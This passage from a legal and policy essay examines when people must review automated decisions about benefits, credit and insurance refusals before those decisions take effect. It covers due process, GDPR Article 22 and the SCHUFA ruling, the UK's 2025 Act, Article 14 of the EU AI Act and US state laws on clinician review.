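Citron argues that courts should weigh the cost of a safeguard against the harm it prevents in later cases too. Suppose an expert charges $100,000 to find out why a system rejected a claim, and a wrong rejection does $5,000 of harm. A court that looks at one claimant would refuse to require the analysis. But if the expert finds a fault that would have affected 500 later claimants, correcting it prevents $2.5 million of harm. A software correction costs almost nothing to apply again, whereas most safeguards cost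 money in every case. When the Supreme Court considered hearings for suspended school pupils, for example, each new suspension would have needed another hearing.

The argument depends on the agency correcting the software for everyone after one person wins. Australia's government did not do that with Robodebt, even after losing repeatedly at a tribunal. The argument also suits systems built from written rules, because an expert can read their code. The code of a model trained on past cases shows little about why it rejected someone, so the expert would have to test the model on many cases, and again after each update.

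The Supreme Court does not require a hearing before a loss caused by an employee's random and unauthorised act, because nobody could have arranged one in time. It lets the victim sue afterwards. An agency could argue that this rule covers programming mistakes because they are accidents. Citron answers that programming errors are common enough for agencies to expect them and provide protection in advance.

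She also observes that agencies may correct only one kind of error. Officials will study what went wrong if a terrorist gets past the software that checks airline passengers, but they probably won't if the software flags a four-year-old.

### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Due process restrains governments, while the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, also covers private companies. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The EU's highest court treats this as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it. An organisation may make such a decision only if one of three exceptions applies:

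- The decision is necessary for a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's rights.
- The person has explicitly consented.

Even then, the person affected must be able to obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Article 22 normally requires a person to take part in the decision before it takes effect, but under the exceptions the machine may act first and a person may step in later. The GDPR's preamble mentions monitoring fraud and tax evasion as something a law could authorise, so a government could allow banks to block suspicious payments automatically.

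The word "solely" leaves a way around the rule, because one company can calculate a score and another can have an employee sign the decision. The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) dealt with such an arrangement. A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after it received negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but refused to disclose which factors it used or how it weighted them. It argued that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions.

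The court rejected this in three steps. A score can count as a "decision", because the GDPR uses that word broadly. SCHUFA produced the score automatically. And the score significantly affected the applicant, since the German court had found that banks almost always refused the loan when the score was too low. Calculating a score is therefore itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it.

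The CJEU also explained that if SCHUFA's score did not count as an automated decision, the applicant could not ask SCHUFA to explain it. She would also learn little from the bank, because banks generally don't know how the score works.

The ruling doesn't define how heavily a lender has to rely on a score. A bank whose staff often lend to people with low scores could argue that it doesn't draw strongly on the scores. A legal test based on how often people follow a score can identify decisions that the score effectively controls, but it can't show whether human involvement improves those decisions.

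The ruling didn't ban credit scores either. It left the German court to decide whether German law validly authorised them.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify EU rules. The new wording would have presented automated decisions as permitted under conditions and let companies rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. According to *The Digital Omnibus*, by the digital rights network EDRi, an early draft by the member states dropped this change. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, and the summary of its GDPR changes in Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) lists none to Article 22. Talks with the European Parliament will begin once it has agreed its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler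 compliance but raise privacy concerns*. The original article remains in force for now.

### Britain's later safeguards

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since given organisations more freedom to act before a person reviews the case. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the British version with new articles that took effect in February 2026. An organisation may now automate most decisions that significantly affect people without fitting them into one of the three exceptions. It still needs a lawful reason to use the data. It must also tell people about such decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

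The Act keeps stricter limits for sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnic origin. A lender can refuse a loan automatically based on income and past debts. But an agency that automatically decides a disability claim using medical records normally needs the claimant's explicit consent or a legal basis tied to a substantial public interest.

The Act also defines a decision as solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved in it, which makes it harder to avoid the safeguards by having someone simply sign off. But the safeguards have no deadline of their own and do not suspend the decision. They therefore protect someone whose only income has stopped much less than a rejected borrower, who can look for another lender while a person reviews the case.

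### What the EU's AI Act asks of overseers

Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, regulates how developers design high-risk systems. These include systems that assess people's creditworthiness or their eligibility for public benefits. The credit category excludes software that detects financial fraud.

Developers must build a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseers should be able to understand its limits, interpret its results, disregard or reverse those results, and stop the system. They should also be aware of automation bias. Under a separate article, the organisation using the system must choose overseers who have the necessary competence, training and authority.

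Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't generally require anyone to review a decision before it takes effect. An agency could comply even if its software stopped benefits immediately, provided that staff could monitor the software and reverse its decisions, although Article 22 of the GDPR might still forbid this. The main exception is for systems that identify people at a distance, such as facial recognition cameras, where two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing and border control if they consider it disproportionate.

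Article 14 was due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed it. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) announced in June that Parliament had approved the changes, and the EU adopted them on 29 June, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. The National Law Review reported in July that the high-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit and benefits, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Benefits agencies therefore have no duty under Article 14 until December 2027.

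### A clinician before every refusal

Several American states require human review before one particular kind of decision, an insurer's refusal to cover care.

Since 1 July 2026, Arizona's House Bill 2175 has required an insurer's medical director to individually review any refusal of a claim or prior authorisation for lack of medical necessity before the insurer issues it. The director must exercise independent medical judgment and may not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source.

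California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, forbids software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a doctor or another qualified health professional may make that decision, and they must consider the patient's history and circumstances. Texas's Senate Bill 815, in force since September 2025, forbids companies that review treatment requests from using an automated system to make, "wholly or partly", a decision to refuse a request. They may still use one for administrative support or to detect fraud.

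Arizona's wording lets a director start from the software's recommendation as long as it isn't the only basis for the refusal. In Texas, a refusal that rests even partly on an automated judgment could be unlawful. The Texas wording protects better against automation bias, but it may also deny a useful warning to a doctor who would have checked it carefully.

None of the three laws sets a minimum time for the review. A doctor who signed refusals in batches without opening the files would struggle to call that an individual review, but a regulator would find it harder to judge a doctor who spent two minutes on each file. Arizona's regulator could compare the number of refusals with the hours medical directors worked, then examine a sample of the files.

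These state laws also have limited reach. Many large employers pay their workers' medical bills themselves, and federal law largely exempts their health plans from state insurance rules. Medicare also follows federal rules.

### Who waits, and at whose expense?

Laws that put a person first can still leave the affected person to bear the cost of waiting.

| Safeguard | Who has to act | Who bears the loss meanwhile | Evidence that it corrects errors |
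|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing before a cut-off (*Goldberg*) | The claimant asks, and the agency holds the hearing | The agency, which keeps paying | The Court cited no error rate |
| Clinician before a refusal (Arizona, California, Texas) | The insurer, in every refusal | The patient, who waits for treatment or payment | Indirect, from reviews under other programmes |
| Hearing after a cut-off (*Mathews*) | The claimant | The claimant, until any back pay arrives | Reversals on appeal |
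| Human intervention on request (UK Act, exceptions to Article 22) | The person affected | The person affected | Neither law requires organisations to publish results |

In *Goldberg*, the claimant is already receiving benefits, so payments continue during a delay. A patient who requests prior authorisation has no treatment yet, so waiting for a doctor's review prolongs the patient's pain. A benefits agency that keeps paying during a review has a reason to finish quickly, but a rule that requires review before an insurer refuses treatment also needs a time limit. California gives most insurers five business days to decide, or 72 hours in urgent cases.

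The figures in *Mathews* provide some evidence that later review corrects errors, though the two sides disputed what the figures meant. Claimants who took their cases as far as a hearing won 58.6% of the time. Of all the agency's adverse decisions, including those that nobody challenged, 12.2% were reversed. About three quarters of these reversals happened earlier, when the state agency reconsidered the case, which took a median of two months. Excluding those earlier reversals, the rate was 3.3%.

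The US Supreme Court doubted that any of these percentages measured fairness. Claimants could submit new evidence at every stage, and doctors examined them again in 30% to 40% of appealed cases, so a reversal didn't prove that the agency's first decision was wrong when made. But a claimant whose benefit was restored on new evidence had still gone months without income, which an earlier examination might have prevented.

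The evidence on clinicians is also incomplete. Approvals rose after physicians reviewed WISeR requests in Texas, which suggests that the physicians did more than sign what the software recommended, but WISeR is a different programme. Arizona's law has applied for only a few months.

The number of mistakes that later review corrects depends heavily on how many people appeal. Suppose an agency is about to wrongly stop 1,000 people's benefits. If caseworkers check every case first and catch half of the mistakes, 500 people never lose their benefits. If the agency acts first, one person in ten appeals, and all of them win, 100 people get their benefits back after weeks or months. Half would have to appeal to correct as many mistakes as the caseworkers did, a far higher rate than in the Michigan and Medicare Advantage cases. However, people who appeal can supply facts that a caseworker would never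 find in the file.

An agency can get much of that advantage without a hearing in every case. It can tell the claimant what it intends to do and why, keep paying if the claimant objects, and have a caseworker check the cases where nobody replies. People who know they aren't eligible might let the payments end, which would leave more time for disputed cases. Others would object only to keep getting paid, as the US Supreme Court feared, but a duty to repay discourages some of them.

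The law can also change who pays for a mistake without changing when the review happens. Chicago had to compensate the owner if it destroyed good food, whereas someone who wins back a disability benefit usually receives only the missed payments. If an agency also had to pay for an eviction caused by its mistake, it would have a financial reason to consider that harm when deciding whether to act before a review.
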